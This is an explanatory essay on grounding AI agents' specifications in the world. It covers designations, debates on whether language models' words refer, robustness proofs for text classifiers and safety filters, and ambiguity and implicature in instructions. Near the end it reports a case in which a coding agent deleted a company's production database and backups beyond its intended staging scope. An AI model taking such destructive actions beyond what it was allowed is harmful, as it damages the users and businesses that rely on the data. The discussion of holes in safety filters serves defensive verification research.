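Software engineers have a way of writing down what a variable is supposed to stand for. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson described it in a 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, which grew out of their feeling, as Zave recalls, that they could not write meaningful specifications until they understood such issues better. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page reproduces their definitions. A designation is an informal description of what an atomic formal term means, where the term refers to the part of the real world that matters to the project. A definition is a formal description of a term that uses other terms, which have definitions or designations of their own. The purchasing agent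 might have one of each:

- **Definition.** *late* is true exactly when *completion date* > *deadline*.
- **Designation.** *completion date* is the calendar day on which the last roofer left the site with all the contracted work done.

A verifier can use the definition but not the designation, which is an English sentence for people. Since definitions can't go on forever, any specification about the world ends in designations, whether its variables get their values from a camera or a contract. Designations are still informal, but they are short enough to review. If the Hartley contract counts the work as complete only when an inspector signs, a reviewer will notice the mismatch at once by reading the designation, but not from the name *completion date* alone.

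The choice of designation also determines how much grounding is left to do. The designers could write this instead:

- **Designation.** *completion date* is the date in the completion field of the supplier's notice.

If the field has a fixed format, the agent can hardly get the value wrong. But the rule's meaning has changed, because it now allows the company to pay for a roof that nobody has started, as long as the notice has an early enough date.

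Smith saw the same temptation in military software. Because designers can't formally specify how people will behave, they come under pressure to describe a system by its internal actions. They end up proving that it will raise a certain line by three volts, when everybody wants it to launch a missile only if the attack is real. The narrow designation is respectable if the company lists "the notice gives the true date" as a separate assumption and stops advertising that its agent never pays for late work.

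A proof that the notice gives the true date would have to cover how the model relates to the world, and Smith, like the later critics of guaranteed safe AI, thought no correctness proof does that. He suggested calling what such proofs establish "relative consistency", and wrote that "we have no theory" of how the model relates to the world. He asks the reader to imagine writing a contract for a refrigerator. A specification that covers temperature, power, price and volume would allow one that flings projectiles across the kitchen when the door opens. It would also seem to rule out a good one whose owner has plugged in a toaster inside it. People manage with such contracts because they use common sense to interpret them. Language models now have much of that common sense, which the programs of 1985 lacked, but that doesn't give us a theory of when it is right.

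He was more hopeful about what Winograd called "systematic domains", such as warehouse inventories, in which people have already clearly laid out the relevant objects, properties and relationships. Telephone companies, he observed, are impressively good at modelling lines and connections, but they could not model what people say on the telephone. A stock database resembles the lines and connections, but an agent that works from suppliers' emails has to deal with the conversations.

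### Whether a language model's words refer

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's words refer to anything. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the sceptical case in 2020 by imagining a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two castaways. The octopus knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and starts answering them. It has never come across a coconut and doesn't know what the word stands for, so its messages seem to mean something only to the castaways. Bender and Koller expected it to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, though a plausible answer doesn't settle whether the words refer.

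Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the sceptics have the wrong idea of reference. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student called Luke who texts the same sentence. Luke has read one false line about Peano (Gödel proved the theorem) and knows nothing else about him. Luke has still said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history in a community of speakers, which leads back to the man. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still call an elm a beech and be wrong. A language model's input consists of words with such histories. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community in the required sense, which may take at least an implicit intention to use words as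 others do.

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions instead. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of human writers, and training must have selected the state because it carries that information. They think fine-tuning for factual accuracy can meet the second condition. In their blog post *The Vector Grounding Problem*, written after the paper's final version appeared, they argue that a camera gives no automatic advantage, because a model that takes in pixels still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. Harnad disagrees, although he too thinks passive input is not enough. He requires a robot that can act on the things its words name.

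Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to Mandelkern and Linzen that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention to borrow it. They cite Saul Kripke's example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. They think language models can't have such intentions. One of their supporting arguments, that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether the word stands for an animal or a piece of sports equipment, is weak because it is true only of the model's first step. The later steps compute representations that depend on the surrounding words.

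In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but holds that the problem remains unsolved. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) takes the middle position that models may have a derivative form of reference inherited from human language. Specialists were divided even before ChatGPT. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

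Most of this makes no difference to a verified agent. Luke refers to Peano but is wrong about him, and an agent's "Hartley" could refer to Hartley Roofing but appear next to the wrong date. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, reference is so easy to achieve that the company can learn nothing about accuracy from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from outputs the two philosophers consider meaningless.

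Two points do carry over. First, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's internal categories may not match human concepts. The category that works as "completed" in training might track whether a document resembles a completion notice. The model's category and the designated meaning would then differ on unusual documents, and tests on ordinary ones would not reveal the difference. Second, if a supplier lets a language model write its notices and Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about intentions, there may be no fact about which month the model meant by "04/05". Asking the model would then not settle the question, though a person at the supplier could still look up when the work ended.

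### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent copies an account number from a form. If the form is a web page or a digital file, the agent copies a string, and a simple program can confirm that every digit matches. If the form is a scan, the agent first has to recognise digits in an image, which is perception in the ordinary sense, although many account-number formats include check digits that catch most misread digits. The number refers to one account because the bank's computers treat it that way, much as "block" referred to blocks in SHRDLU's world. Once an employee has confirmed that the account is Hartley Roofing's, the agent has nothing like object recognition left to do.

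Suppose a painter, whose deadline is also 30 April, sends an email on Saturday 2 May 2026 that says "Finished last Friday." The date may be 1 May, which is a day late, or 24 April, which is early. Most people would call 1 May "yesterday", so the painter probably means 24 April, but this painter may use the phrase differently. The agent also needs to know the day on which the painter wrote the email. If a colleague forwards it on Monday 11 May and the agent counts back from there, it gets 8 May. The painter can clear up the doubt in one line, and once somebody has fixed the starting day and the meaning of "last", a simple program can calculate the date without error.

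A photograph of the wall would have the opposite strengths. The camera's clock would give the date and time to the second, but the agent would have to judge whether the wall was finished.

The contract promises payment for "satisfactory work", but the agent can't learn from any document or photograph who must be satisfied or what would satisfy them. Designers can replace the phrase with a less vague definition, such as no leaks during the first thirty days, but a roof can meet that definition and still be badly built. They can let a language model judge, but then the specification rests on an unproved opinion. Or they can designate *work satisfactory* as "the architect has signed the certificate". That would be an evasion if the contract promised good work and mentioned no architect. But if both parties agreed that the architect's signature decides the matter, the designation captures their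 agreement. The agent then has to check only for a signature, which is easier than judging the roof, although someone still has to establish that the signature is genuine.

### Variables sorted by how hard they are to ground

It is more informative to sort the variables by what makes a value correct, because the three cases differ too much for a single verdict on text to be useful.

| Kind of variable | Examples | What makes a value correct | What remains unproved |
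|---|---|---|---|
| The text itself | Contents of a file, wording of a contract clause | The characters | Almost nothing |
| An entry that creates the fact | Contract price, account number, booking status | The official record | That the agent has the official record and the right entry |
| An instrument's record | Server time stamp, meter reading | The quantity measured | The instrument's error, which an engineer can often bound |
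| A reported event | Completion date, delivery of goods | What happened | That the agent understood the author and that the author was right |
| A judgement | Satisfactory work, harm | A standard that people apply case by case | Nearly everything, unless the rule names someone whose decision counts |

Unlike a vision system, an agent has no separate object to detect when the fact is about the text itself or is created by an entry. For example, the contract price is £12,000 because the signed contract contains that figure. Instruments' records are as reliable as the instruments. Reported events are easier for the agent than for a vision system, but only because a person has already observed them, so the guarantee depends on that person as well as on the language model. Neither words nor pixels help much with judgements, and designers usually do best to find out who has the right to decide.

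Only the wording of a contract clause belongs in the top row. An exact copy of the clause about thirty days doesn't show whether the clause grants a grace period or sets the time for payment.

Words tend to be easier to tie to the world when an agent's work stays inside a computer. "Never overwrite a file in the archive folder" mentions only files and folders, and the operating system can report on both, so an agent can follow the rule without a model of anything outside the machine. "Never delete a file that somebody still needs" is harder to follow, because whether somebody still needs a file is a fact about people and may not be written down anywhere.

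## What robustness proofs for text models certify

An agent that reads ordinary prose needs a neural network to fill in its variables. When researchers prove something about a neural network, it is usually local robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged. They developed the method mainly for images, where it makes the most sense.

### What the proof establishes for an image

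An image classifier receives a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and computes a score for every label. The label with the highest score wins. A local robustness specification takes one image x and a small number ε, and requires that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε,

where f is the label. The set of permitted images is called an ε-cube. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an annual contest between verifiers. One of its problems might consist of a network that recognises handwritten digits, one image, a value of ε and a time limit.

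No test can try every image in the cube, but a verifier can cover them all with interval arithmetic. Suppose pixel *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, pixel *b* lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the first layer of the network computes 2*a* − *b*. The result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier passes this interval to the next layer and continues until it has an interval for each label's score. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network labels every image in the cube "pedestrian".

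If the intervals overlap, the verifier has proved nothing either way. This happens often, because the method ignores how quantities depend on each other. If *a* lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts *a* − *a* between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. This excess width builds up with each layer. Better verifiers track some of these dependencies or split the cube into pieces, which takes more computing.

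The specification doesn't define what a pedestrian is. A network that labels every image "pedestrian" is perfectly robust, and one that misclassifies a person as a shadow in one image may provably do the same in every slightly altered version of that image. The proof also covers only a chosen set of images and slight alterations of them, so it doesn't cover the new images a car will encounter on the road.

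Robustness is still a reasonable stand-in for correct recognition. If ε is small, a person would see the same thing in every image in the cube, so when the original label is right, the proof extends that one human judgement to infinitely many images.

### Small changes to a sentence

A small change to a text can completely change its meaning. "The roof is finished" and "The roof is not finished" differ by one word, and "04/05" and "05/04" contain the same characters in a different order. Texts with no words in common can also mean the same thing. In 2026, "Completed 04/05" and "We wrapped up on the early May bank holiday" can both mean that the work finished on 4 May.

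Whether a "not" matters also depends on the task. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) accepted "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" as an altered version of the same user question without "not", since both are about what the chatbot is. But they left negation out when they altered medical queries, because it is unclear whether "no pain when straightening knee" still counts as a medical query.

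In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) call it an open problem to define a neighbourhood of a text that is both meaningful and practical to compute with. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that nobody has an adequate mathematical model of how changes to a text affect its meaning.

Language models convert words and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings, so a verifier can still draw an ε-cube around an embedding. But almost no point in that cube corresponds to a sentence, whereas every point in an image's cube is at least a picture.

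### Lists of permitted words

Some early proofs for text used a list of permitted changes instead of a measure of distance. Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, required a classifier to give a text the same label under every combination of permitted word substitutions. With four substitutes for each of ten words, there are 5^10 versions, or nearly ten million. Jia and colleagues put intervals around the vectors of the permitted words and passed the intervals through the network, so they didn't have to test each version. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) uses a similar method.

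People can read such a list and object to it, which they can't do with a cube of numbers. But the right list depends on the task. For example, Casadio and colleagues point out that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing words one for one also can't turn "Completed 04/05" into the sentence about the bank holiday.

Interval bounds work only for shallow networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, an early language model, because the bounds grow exponentially with depth. Randomised smoothing works on larger models by classifying many randomly reworded copies of a text and taking the most common answer. *SAFER* (2020) certifies classifiers this way, but its certificate relies on a statistical test at a significance level such as 1%, so it can occasionally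 be wrong.

In the 2022 paper, certified robustness reached 76.45% on IMDB film reviews and 90.58% on Yelp reviews. In both cases the classifier only had to decide whether the reviewer was pleased, and most changes of wording don't alter that judgement.

### Boxes around meanings

Casadio and colleagues asked how many real sentences fall inside the regions that verifiers check. They use the term *embedding gap* for the mismatch between a region of vectors and the meaning it is supposed to represent. Most vectors in a region don't correspond to any sentence, and a sentence with a different meaning may fall inside it.

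Their example is a filter that sits in front of a chatbot and catches questions that need a carefully controlled answer. They used one dataset of 6,800 sentences, half of which ask, or may be asking, whether the other party is a robot. Another contains 2,917 queries, of which 1,417 are medical. The method has five steps:

1. Generate variants of each sentence, from typing errors and dropped words to complete rephrasings by a language model.
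2. Use an existing embedding model to convert the sentences and their variants into vectors.
3. Draw a region. A *geometric* region can be a cube of fixed size around one sentence. A *semantic* region is a box just large enough to hold a sentence and its variants.
4. Train a small classifier on the vectors, and ask a verifier whether it gives the right label at every point in each region.
5. Count how many variants fall inside the regions, and how many sentences of the other class do.

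The classifier takes 30 numbers as input and has two layers, with about 4,200 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It labels roughly 94% of unseen sentences correctly in both datasets. The table gives results for this classifier with ERAN, a verifier that is fast but proves less than an exact verifier.

| Dataset | Region around each sentence | Regions proved | Variants inside any region |
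|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | Box around word-level variants | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical queries | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical queries | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical queries | Box around rephrasings | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes have excellent scores but are nearly useless. In the medical dataset they contain 10 of 11,209 variants, so even a typing error usually moves a query out of its cube. Larger cubes contain many more variants, but ERAN can prove almost nothing about them. The semantic boxes contain more variants than the larger cubes, and ERAN can prove more about them. For robot questions, the two have about the same average volume, so the boxes' shape must account for much of the improvement.

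Marabou, an exact verifier, proved the classifier robust on 11.69% of the semantic boxes for robot questions and 61.57% of those for medical queries. When Casadio and colleagues also trained the classifier on the hardest points in the boxes, these figures rose to 45.12% and 82.24%.

The last column of the table overstates how many variants were certified, because it includes variants in every region, even those that ERAN could not prove. In later experiments, with a wider mix of variants, Casadio and colleagues counted only variants in proved boxes. At best, these boxes held 21.65% of the variants of robot questions and 70.6% of the variants of medical queries. Even those figures may be too high for real use, because the researchers generated the test variants from the dataset's own sentences, with the same methods they used to build the boxes, and real users will word their questions in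 other ways.

For the same classifiers, only three of the 3,400 boxes for robot questions were proved and also contained a sentence of the other class, and no proved medical box contained one. One such sentence was "You a chump" (a variant of "Are you a chump?"), which the classifier therefore provably treats as a question about being a robot.

The variants are less reliable than the proofs. A language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question of whether the listener is human. Two annotators checked a sample of model-written variants of robot questions. One thought that 78% still deserved the same label and the other 70%, and across the whole study they often disagreed about which variants did. If a box contains variants whose meaning has changed enough to need a different label,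 a proof that the classifier gives everything in the box the same label also proves that it mislabels some of them.

The proof also applies only after an embedding model has converted a sentence into a vector. That model, which has 22 million parameters in the best-performing version, does most of the language processing. The proof does not show that it places sentences with similar meanings close together.

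### Larger models

Researchers have since reached larger models, mostly by proving properties of small parts of them. The main exception is the work of Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026). In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, they verify whole text classifiers that are transformers, like today's language models. The classifiers have one to six layers, and each proof lets the vector of a single word vary. They could certify changes up to 3.6 times as large as the previous best method could, but they describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

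Kezins and colleagues studied three classifiers that detect toxic prompts, including one built on Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 10,000 toxic statements through each model and drew boxes around the vectors it produced just before its final step. That step is essentially a weighted sum, so simple arithmetic finds the worst point in a box, however large the rest of the model is. For all three models, the boxes contained points that the classifier would let through.

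Kezins and colleagues call these points safety holes. But they can't convert a point back into words, so they don't know whether any toxic sentence maps to one. A box around Llama's vectors also contained only 23% of the toxic statements they held back for testing.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) certifies single attention heads, the components that relate the words of a text to one another. GPT-2 small, an old language model, has 144 of them. Finding a head's exact worst case is NP-hard in general (so an efficient method probably doesn't exist), even for two words whose vectors vary within boxes. But if each word can change only to others on a list, the exact answer is efficient to compute. This is encouraging for readable lists of substitutes, although a bound on one head is far from a bound on the whole model's answer.

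The verified networks are much smaller than those that run agents. The sentence classifier in the 2026 competition has about 4,000 parameters, and the largest network there, an image classifier, has 138 million. Llama 3.3 70B, the oldest of the models mentioned earlier for building world models, has 70 billion, about 500 times as many as the image classifier and 17 million times as many as the sentence classifier. Casadio and colleagues list a statistical certificate for a model closer to that size, with roughly a billion parameters.

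Verifiers are improving quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that the runner-up in 2026 was a verifier that its makers built in two months with an AI coding agent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. But faster verifiers will not determine which changes to a text preserve its meaning.

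### A robustness proof for the invoice

Suppose the company wants a robustness proof for the agent that pays Hartley Roofing. A correct agent must record a different completion date when a small change to the notice alters the date itself, as when changing one digit turns 4 May into 5 May. It would therefore violate the obvious specification, which is that the recorded date must stay the same under small changes to the notice.

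The company could narrow the specification by keeping the characters of the date fixed and listing changes that should make no difference, such as a new greeting or "finished" in place of "completed". The proof would have to show that the agent records the same date for every combination of these changes. If verifiers could handle a model that large, this would be better than testing, especially against a dishonest supplier, who would gain nothing by choosing among the listed wordings. But it would not have stopped the company from paying for late work, because the agent read "04/05" as 5 April and the proof could confirm that it does so in every version of the notice.

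Today, a small verified classifier could do the more modest job of flagging notices that hint at unfinished work, such as "just the gutters left to do", for an employee to check. Casadio and colleagues recommend verifying regions around the class that a filter must catch. A harmless notice that lands in one of these regions then takes the employee a minute to check. If the company verified regions around "work complete" instead, a notice about an unfinished roof could land in one and would provably pass.

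Only sampling can show how often that would happen. In the medical experiment, none of 12,709 variants of non-medical queries landed in a proved box. Even if those variants had been independent samples of real messages, this would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 4,200. That bound is far above the two in ten million per field needed to match the proof about the agent's actions.

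## Ambiguity, underspecification and implicature in instructions

When an agent misreads a completion date, someone can look up the right one. Better reading doesn't resolve some instructions, because even a careful person may be unable to tell from the words what the agent should do. For example, "Pay the Hartley invoice if the work was finished on time" leaves three kinds of gaps.

### Three gaps in one instruction

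Suppose the company extended Hartley Roofing's deadline from 30 April to 7 May, and the roofers finished on 4 May. "On time" could refer to either deadline. The agent should pay if it refers to the extended deadline and hold the money if it refers to the original. A text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings, as this instruction does. The manager who wrote it presumably meant one of them, so the agent can ask which.

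Now suppose the roof is watertight but the gutters are still on the lorry. The instruction doesn't mention partly finished work. The agent could pay nothing, pay for the roof alone, or hold back a tenth until the gutters are up. This is underspecification, where the text has one meaning but leaves open something the agent must decide. The manager may never have thought about gutters. If so, "Which did you mean?" has no answer, and somebody has to make a new decision.

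An implicature is something a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words. A manager who tells an agent to "pay the invoice" also conveys that the agent should pay it once, from the usual account. An agent that paid twice, or paid from the pension fund, would still have paid the invoice. The manager takes both points for granted and would be surprised if the agent asked about them. A speaker can also cancel an implicature without contradiction, as in "Pay the Hartley invoice, but from the reserve account this time."

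A formal specification has to define a single set of acceptable outcomes. The wording of an ambiguous instruction describes two sets, and the author means one of them. The wording of an underspecified instruction describes one set, but the author hasn't decided which of its members are acceptable. When an author relies on implicature, the wording describes a larger set than the one the author has in mind.

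Not all researchers make the same distinctions. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reserves "underspecification" for a request that lacks information the agent needs to succeed. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any omission of an essential requirement that leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. That definition includes requirements that any colleague would take for granted, which are implicatures in the sense used here.

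### Scope, and words like "today"

"Every order must be approved by a manager" is ambiguous, although each of its words is clear. It has two translations into logic:

∀o (Order(o) → ∃m (Manager(m) ∧ Approves(m, o)))

∃m (Manager(m) ∧ ∀o (Order(o) → Approves(m, o)))

The upper formula requires a manager to approve each order, but not necessarily the same manager each time. The lower one requires a single manager to approve them all. If Ann approves two orders and Bob approves a third, the company has satisfied the upper formula and broken the lower one. Linguists call this scope ambiguity. Whatever satisfies the lower formula also satisfies the upper one, so a verifier that enforces the lower formula is never too lenient, but it may block orders that the company meant to allow.

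A single word or the structure of a sentence can also make an instruction ambiguous. "Clear the Hartley account" could mean settling it or deleting it. In "Pay the roofers and painters who have sent a notice", "who have sent a notice" may apply to both groups or only to the painters.

"Today" always means the day of speaking, but the date it refers to depends on when somebody uses it. Philosophers call such words indexicals, and "I", "here" and "now" are others. A formula needs a fixed value, which for an ordinary message is the date the author sent it. Suppose the manager writes "Don't pay anything today" on a Friday. If the agent stores the sentence and takes "today" from its own clock each time it checks the rule, it will refuse payments every day, not just that Friday. But "Every morning, check today's notices" does need a new date for each run.

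### How people convey more than they say

The standard account of implicature comes from Grice's "Logic and Conversation", a 1967 lecture published in 1975. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) retells his best-known example. One person asks another how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and the second person replies that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The second person implies, without saying it, that the friend is likely to steal.

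Grice explained this by treating conversation as a joint activity. His cooperative principle is that people contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He spelled this out in four groups of maxims, and listeners draw conclusions by assuming that speakers follow these maxims.

| Maxims | What a speaker should do | Example | What the reader infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Say as much as the purpose needs, and no more | "Pay the first two Hartley invoices" | Leave the third alone |
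| Quality | Say only what they believe and have evidence for | "The Hartley job is finished" | The writer has grounds for saying so |
| Relation | Be relevant | "The Hartley invoice is due", in reply to "Anything for me to do?" | Pay it |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | "Check the notice and pay the invoice" | Check before paying |

Quantity also explains scalar implicature, in which a weak word suggests that a stronger one would be false. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) gives the textbook case, "Some students passed the exam", which implies that not all of them did. The listener reasons that a cooperative speaker who knew that everyone had passed would have said "all", which is more informative and just as easy to say, so probably not everyone did. By the same reasoning, a company that receives a notice reading "We have replaced some of the tiles" can infer that the job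 isn't finished, even though the sentence would be literally true of a finished roof.

The word "if" in the Hartley instruction also carries an implicature. Taken literally, "Pay the invoice if the work was finished on time" leaves open what to do if the work was late. Readers take it to mean "and otherwise don't", because a manager who wanted to pay regardless would have little reason to state the condition.

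The maxims can also help classify bad instructions. *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) treats an incomplete instruction as a violation of Quantity and an ambiguous one as a violation of Manner. Language models may not need the maxims to work out what people mean, however. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) had models judge which maxims an utterance breaks and then generate interpretations that would explain the breach. This matched people's interpretations better than asking a model directly. But with one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the maxims worked about as well, and the step that looked for breaches flagged nearly every maxim, whereas people flagged few.

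### Common ground

Readers use common ground, as well as the sentence itself, to work out what is relevant and what goes without saying. Common ground is the set of beliefs that both parties share and take each other to share. An agent can identify the "usual account" only if it knows which account the company's payments normally come from. If the manager and the agent have both seen the email that extended the deadline, "on time" probably means by 7 May. If only the manager has seen it, the agent will misunderstand the phrase.

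In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) shows how much ordinary words depend on this shared knowledge. When one person says "he will come", "he" means Fred because Fred is the only man in sight. When the other replies "we will set off then", "then" means the time of Fred's arrival, because the previous remark made that time prominent. "We" may or may not include Fred, depending on what else the two speakers know.

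Worden argues that a neural network needs a provably safe guardrail, and that a world model could provide one. Since an AI system's actions affect people as well as objects, the model has to cover the social and mental worlds too. The common ground with a user is a subset of that model, containing facts such as "she knows that I know there is a fire". He wants engineers to build the world model with symbolic methods or conventional software so that they can prove things about it, and he cites his own working model as evidence that this is possible.

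Part of Worden's case rests on the contentious claim that language models have no facts, only patterns of words, but the requirement doesn't depend on that claim. A verifier can enforce "from the usual account" only if the world model has a variable for the usual account, and it can't choose between two deadlines if the model contains only one. Worden also says his theory can show that the speaker's and the listener's versions of the common ground still match after each utterance. This is less reassuring, because the result concerns a speaker and a listener who both work as his model describes, and a busy manager may not. Whether the agent's record of what the manager knows is true remains an empirical question.

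Agents that work for the same person for months could build common ground by asking questions. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested eight frontier agents on tasks governed by a user's standing rules, which the agents could have learned in earlier sessions. Giving the agents the missing rules raised their accuracy by 62.1 to 76.6 percentage points. The agents seldom discovered the rules on their own, and they still uncovered few when prompted or forced to ask questions. The users and their rules were synthetic, so the effect may differ in size in real offices.

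### What a literal formula leaves out

A faithful translation of the instruction's literal content is short:

finished on time → the agent makes a payment on the invoice

What the manager conveyed is longer:

finished on time → the agent makes exactly one payment on the invoice, from the usual account

not finished on time → the agent makes no payment on the invoice

An agent that pays every invoice twice on arrival satisfies the literal version of the instruction. The company's separate payment rule stops payments for late work but not the duplicate, because each payment is within the contract price.

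Literal formalization loses implicatures because they are not part of what makes a sentence true. In logic, "check the notice and pay the invoice" is equivalent to "pay the invoice and check the notice", so a translator who preserves only truth conditions has no reason to keep the order. The translator also cannot simply add each implicature as another formula, because adding premises in classical logic never removes a conclusion, whereas an implicature can be withdrawn. For example, "pay the invoice" suggests paying from the usual account, but not if the speaker adds "from the reserve account this time".

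People seldom notice what an instruction leaves out, because an employee who reads it fills in the rest from habit. An agent that searches for the plan that best satisfies a formula won't do this unless somebody has built it in. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) uses the request "Delete old documents to free up space". The user doesn't want to lose active projects or files that have no backup, but an agent that maximizes free space will start with the largest old files, which may include irreplaceable work. Many plans that fit the words would do no harm, but the harder the agent optimizes, the less likely it is to pick one of them. If the formula contains only the literal request, the verifier will approve the deletion.

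*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case. An agent at the company PocketOS was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The user meant it to stay there, but nothing in the instruction enforced that limit. The agent deleted the company's production database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

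*AURA* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much a purely literal reader misses. It used 100 questions that hide what the person needs, such as "Where is X?" from somebody who wants to know whether X is free. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 1 on how well they met the hidden need. Literal replies averaged 0.223, an ordinary agent 0.733, and an agent with a separate step for inferring intent 0.804. Most of the improvement came without the separate step, so current models already infer many implicatures unprompted. A pipeline loses this ability if it has such a model translate an instruction word for word into a formula and then plans from the formula alone.

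Designers can make recurring implicatures explicit. For example, the rule "No invoice number receives more than one payment" is easy to formalize, and a company needs to write it only once. Expectations specific to one job are harder to formalize because nobody knows in advance which will matter.

### Whether models notice

Early tests measured whether language models could recognise ambiguity in single sentences. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 linguist-annotated examples. Each example pairs two sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If the first sentence is ambiguous, more than one answer can be right. For instance, the rule about orders implies "One manager must approve everything" on only one of its readings. Crowdworkers judged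 GPT-4's attempts to write out the different meanings correct 32% of the time, compared with 90% for those in the dataset.

*Correct-Detect* (2025) later tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on a small subset of AmbiEnt, and the models acknowledged the ambiguity in at most 21% of cases. All three models are now old, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the dataset. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) uses it to look for patterns in a model's internal activity that distinguish an ambiguous sentence from a clarified version. It treats ambiguities of scope, word meaning, sentence structure and context separately, since models may represent them differently.

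Yang and colleagues studied omissions instead. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and wrote prompts that each stated only some of them. In 41.1% of cases, a model still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format but only 22.9% for those that apply only in certain conditions, such as a warning about bad weather. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, accuracy fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones.

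The models in that study are also old, but the instability is a problem for any safety argument. If an agent avoids paying an invoice twice only because its current model does so by default, no proof covers that behaviour, and the next update could end it. Stating every requirement didn't fully solve the problem, since accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as the prompts grew longer. A verified agent has some advantage, because a verifier checks every formula even when the list is long.

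### Whether agents ask

An agent can ask for missing information, which question-answering tests usually don't allow, leaving the model to guess. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025, first titled *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to rewrite 500 bug reports with less detail. Coding agents worked from the full report, the short version alone, or the short version with a simulated user who knew the missing details. When required to ask questions about the short reports, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report performance. When a neutral prompt let it choose whether to ask, it failed to do so for 44% of the short reports. A strongly worded prompt cut that to 18%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any of the prompts.

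Newer benchmarks compare an agent's success when instructions are complete, when they have gaps, and when the agent may ask questions. The benchmarks measure success differently, so the figures below are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Agents | Full instructions | Gaps, no answers | Gaps, answers available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
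| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Huang and colleagues | Average of 20 systems | 76.5% | 0–33.7% | 3.2–36.8% (estimated) |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 78.1% | Not reported | 41.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Four models, first plan workable | 72–95% | Not reported | 2–42% |

Pu and colleagues deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks that agents carry out with software tools, and counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. The resulting drop in success is steeper than it would be in an office, because they chose tasks that the strongest agents could do with full instructions, then picked half the altered versions because agents always failed them. Agents also behaved differently when the prompt implied that questions would be a burden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions when the prompt described the user as a busy executive, and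 266 when it described a supervisor waiting to help. It also recovered less of the lost performance with the busy executive.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 516 everyday tasks in simulated apps. An agent told to return "the shirt I bought last week" may find several shirts in the order history, or find that the larger size the user wants has sold out. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of tasks. GPT-5.5's score nearly doubled when it received the user's knowledge in advance, so its main difficulty was getting that knowledge from the user.

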